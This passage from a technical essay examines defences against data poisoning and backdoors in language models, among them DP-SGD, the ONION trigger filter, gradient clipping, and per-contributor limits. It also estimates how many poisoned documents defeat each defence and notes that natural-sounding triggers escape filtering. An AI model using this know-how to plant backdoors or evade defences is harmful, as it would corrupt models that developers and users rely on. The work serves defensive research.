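DP-SGD almost eliminated the backdoor with 67 poisoned examples, halved its success with 673 and had practically no effect with 3,367. Waheed and colleagues relate this pattern to the group bound, which weakens as the number of poisoned examples grows. When thousands of examples push the model toward the same change, limiting the influence of each one can't prevent it.

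The defence worked much better in the experiment than it was guaranteed to. At ε = 1, the group bound allows five poisoned examples to raise the chance of an outcome from 1% to certainty, and at ε = 8 it allows one to do so. The experiment used 67, and they had very little effect at either setting. An attacker who designed the examples to survive clipping and noise might do better, and the guarantee wouldn't rule that out.

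ONION, a filter that uses another language model to detect and delete out-of-place words, kept the attack's success rate between about 7% and 8% regardless of how many examples were poisoned, because it removed the trigger. It reduced accuracy by roughly two percentage points. The defense depends on the trigger being conspicuous, and ONION would have trouble with one that occurs naturally in users' requests, like the more successful trigger in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

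Earlier findings on differential privacy and backdoors were mixed. According to *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023), the clipping experiments of Hong and colleagues showed little promise against backdoors. Matthew Jagielski and Alina Oprea later argued that differential privacy is not in itself a defence against poisoning. The table suggests that one reason for the disagreement is the number of poisons used in each test, since DP-SGD would look like an excellent defence against only 67 poisons but useless against 3,367.

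DP-SGD also failed against an attack with a different aim. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes poisons that make a language model memorise other people's private records, which the attacker has never seen. With DP-SGD, the model no longer reproduced the records directly, but it still assigned the true record a higher probability than similar false ones, so the attacker could identify it by comparing their probabilities. This worked even with as much noise as could be added while keeping the model useful. Differential privacy covers anything that can be computed from a model, including such comparisons, so the attack's success suggests that the guarantee at these noise levels was too weak to prevent the leak.

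### What separate gradients cost

Storing 1,000 separate gradients takes four terabytes for a model with a billion parameters and 52 terabytes for one with 13 billion. Clipping doesn't require storing them all at once, because a program can compute one gradient, clip it, add it to a running sum and delete it. But handling examples one at a time gives up most of the speed that graphics processors gain by handling many together.

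Fine-tuning can require much less memory. Waheed and colleagues trained only a classification layer and small added matrices called low-rank adapters. With three million trainable parameters, for example, 1,000 separate gradients take only 12 gigabytes, so a trainer could store them all and apply a trimmed mean or a spectral filter.

For pretraining, cheaper methods compute only the length of each gradient. Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*, compare several of them. In a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, each token t contributes a gradient equal to the product of two vectors, its input xₜ and the error signal yₜ at the layer's output. The example's gradient is the sum of these products over all tokens. Its squared length is

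Σₜ Σᵤ (xₜ · xᵤ)(yₜ · yᵤ)

where t and u both run over all tokens in the example. A program can evaluate this expression without building the gradient itself.

Ghost clipping, which Xuechen Li and colleagues developed for private language models, first computes the length of each example's gradient. It then scales down the loss of any example whose gradient is too long and computes the summed gradient in a second pass. The memory required grows with the square of the sequence length. According to Gray and colleagues, the method reduces data transfer only if twice the square of the sequence length is less than the number of weights in the layer. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, this condition holds for sequences of 2,000 tokens but not for 4,000.

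Gray and colleagues proposed computing each example's gradient one layer at a time, measuring the gradients' lengths and summing the gradients immediately. This takes about as much arithmetic as ordinary training, whatever the sequence length, but the program has to hold one layer's gradients for every example in the batch. These take up about two gigabytes for 32 examples and a layer of the size above.

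Clipping needs only the length of each gradient, but a median or a trimmed mean needs every coordinate. Krum and similar rules need the distances between gradients. A program could obtain these with the same formula by taking t from one example and u from another. For 1,000 examples, there are about 500,000 pairs, so this would take roughly 500 times the work of computing the lengths alone.

### Cheaper measurements that nobody has tested on poisons

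Of the methods Gray and colleagues tested, the one that needs the least computation looks only at normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network and contain very few of its parameters. They wrote a program that measures the per-example gradient lengths in these layers without slowing training. They used these lengths to estimate the gradient noise scale, which is the total variance of the per-example gradients divided by the squared length of their mean. In a model with 111 million parameters, the noise scale of the normalisation layers closely tracked that of the whole network. They used this estimate to adjust the batch size during training, which cut training time by 18%.

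The method was not tested on poisoned examples. A noise scale averages over many examples, so an estimate from the normalisation layers can be accurate even if some examples have ordinary gradients in those layers and unusual ones elsewhere. Clipping based only on these layers would not limit the influence of a poisoned example of that kind.

The noise scale, which trainers often use as a guide to the best batch size, also shows how far an adversary can shift the aggregated gradient. If the batch size n equals the noise scale, the total standard deviation of the gradients is √n times the length of their mean. With one poisoned example per batch, no aggregator can guarantee an error below √(1/(n − 2)) total standard deviations, which is slightly more than the length of the mean. At this batch size, a guarantee based only on total variance therefore can't ensure that the model moves in the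 right direction.

*SGD with Clipping is Secretly Estimating the Median Gradient* (Schaipp, Garrigos and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that doesn't need a separate gradient for each example. The training program keeps a running estimate m of the gradient. At each step it computes a new gradient g, shortens the difference g − m to length τ if it is longer, and adds the result to m. The estimate moves by at most τ per step, however extreme the new gradient is. If the model didn't change, m would eventually settle near the geometric median of the gradients. Like ordinary momentum, the method stores only one extra vector.

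In tests with artificial noise of infinite variance, this estimate stayed accurate, while ordinary momentum failed. Schaipp and colleagues also trained three small language models. The method did better than momentum on two tasks and equally well on the third, but it did worse than Adam, the usual choice for language models.

None of these tests included poisons, and the method probably gives little protection against the backdoors described above, because each new gradient g is normally the average of a whole batch. A poison with an ordinary gradient changes the average of 1,000 examples by only a thousandth of its distance from the mean, far less than the average varies from batch to batch. The method would protect against a batch whose average is extreme, but would hardly reduce the effect of one poison in an ordinary batch.

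### Private language models

Some developers limit the influence of every piece of training text, though their aim is privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a one-billion-parameter Google model trained with differential privacy from the start, on the same mixture of data as Gemma 2. The model was the largest open-weight language model trained this way when it was released. Google states a guarantee of ε at most 2, with δ about 10⁻¹⁰, for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. By Google's own comparison, models trained this way are about as capable as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier.

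An ε of 2 limits poisoning only weakly. Two poisoned sequences could raise the chance of an outcome from 1% to 55%, and with three the group bound gives no limit. The guarantee also applies per sequence, and a document can fill more than one. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them would fill about 410 sequences. DP-SGD may protect a model far beyond its guarantee, as it did with the sentiment classifier, but that remains untested for models trained privately from the start.

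A guarantee covering 250 poisons is possible in principle but would make training very difficult. If training runs for T steps with noise level σ, and each example enters one batch on average, then each poison causes a shift of about 1/(σ√T) standard deviations of the noise, according to the earlier approximation for DP-SGD.

If σ is 3 in the run of 130,000 steps with batches of 1,000, all 250 poisoned examples together shift the outcome by at most about 0.23 standard deviations, which could raise the chance of a backdoor from 1% to 1.8%. But with 13 billion parameters, the noise vector at each step has a length of about 340,000, while the sum of 1,000 gradients clipped to length 1 has a length of at most 1,000, so a model trained from scratch would probably learn very little.

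Larger batches help a large model learn from noisy gradients, because the sum of the gradients grows with the batch while the noise stays the same, but they also weaken its protection against poisoned examples. With a million examples per batch, the run has only 130 steps, and each poisoned example shifts the outcome 32 times as far. About 80 poisoned examples could then raise the chance of a backdoor from 1% to 50%.

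### Limits for each contributor

Limiting the influence of each example is a defense only against an adversary who has few examples. If every gradient has length at most 1, someone who supplies 3,000 examples can shift the sum of the gradients over one pass through the data by as much as 3,000. Lowering the limit doesn't change the adversary's share of the total, because it shortens the gradients of clean examples too.

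Grouping examples by source before applying the limit keeps a person from gaining influence by submitting more examples. If 1,000 people each send one combined gradient of length at most 1, a single hostile person can supply at most a thousandth of the total. The same limit applies to honest contributors, so the model learns less from the people who wrote the most.

In federated learning, each device sends a single update. In 2022, Virat Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that earlier research had assumed far too many hostile devices. In systems with millions of devices, they considered it unrealistic for an attacker to control more than about 0.1%. At such low shares, attacks on overall accuracy did little harm, even if the server's only defense was to shorten overlong updates. The study concerned average accuracy, so it doesn't rule out backdoors planted by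 a small share of hostile devices.

The protection also depends on having many contributors. In the federated version of *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, one hostile client out of ten was enough to make the model leak secrets held by the others. A limit that treats all clients equally still leaves that client a tenth of the influence.

Tournesol, a website on which volunteers compare videos to decide which ones it should recommend, limits each person's pull on the shared scores. It first estimates how each contributor would score a video, then combines these personal scores with a modified median. In its basic form, the shared score s is the value that minimises

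s²/(2L) + Σᵢ wᵢ |s − xᵢ|

where xᵢ is contributor i's score, wᵢ is that person's voting weight and L sets the strength of the limit. The first term pulls the score towards zero. At the minimum, s/L equals the total weight of the contributors who want a higher score minus the total weight of those who want a lower one. A new contributor with weight w can therefore move the score by at most Lw.

Suppose L is 0.1, every weight is 1 and all contributors give a video a score of 10. The shared score is 0.1 with one contributor and 3 with 30, and it reaches 10 only with 100. This prevents one person from deciding the score of a video that nobody else has rated, but it also means 100 honest people have to agree before the score fully reflects their opinion.

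One person who opens 100 accounts can still produce the same result. Tournesol therefore makes voting weight depend on trust. Contributors gain trust when they use an email address from a recognised provider and when trusted users vouch for them. When many untrusted accounts rate a video, the site lowers their weight so that they can't outvote the trusted ones.

Web text rarely comes with such information. A trainer could treat each website as one contributor, but many people write on the same site. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that training datasets take from Wikipedia. The altered text would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset. That share is about 1,700 times that of the 250 poisoned documents in the largest run. Treating Wikipedia as one contributor would limit this attack, but it would limit the site's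 honest editors just as much. If an attacker spread 250 documents over 250 websites, a limit per website would work no better than a limit per example.
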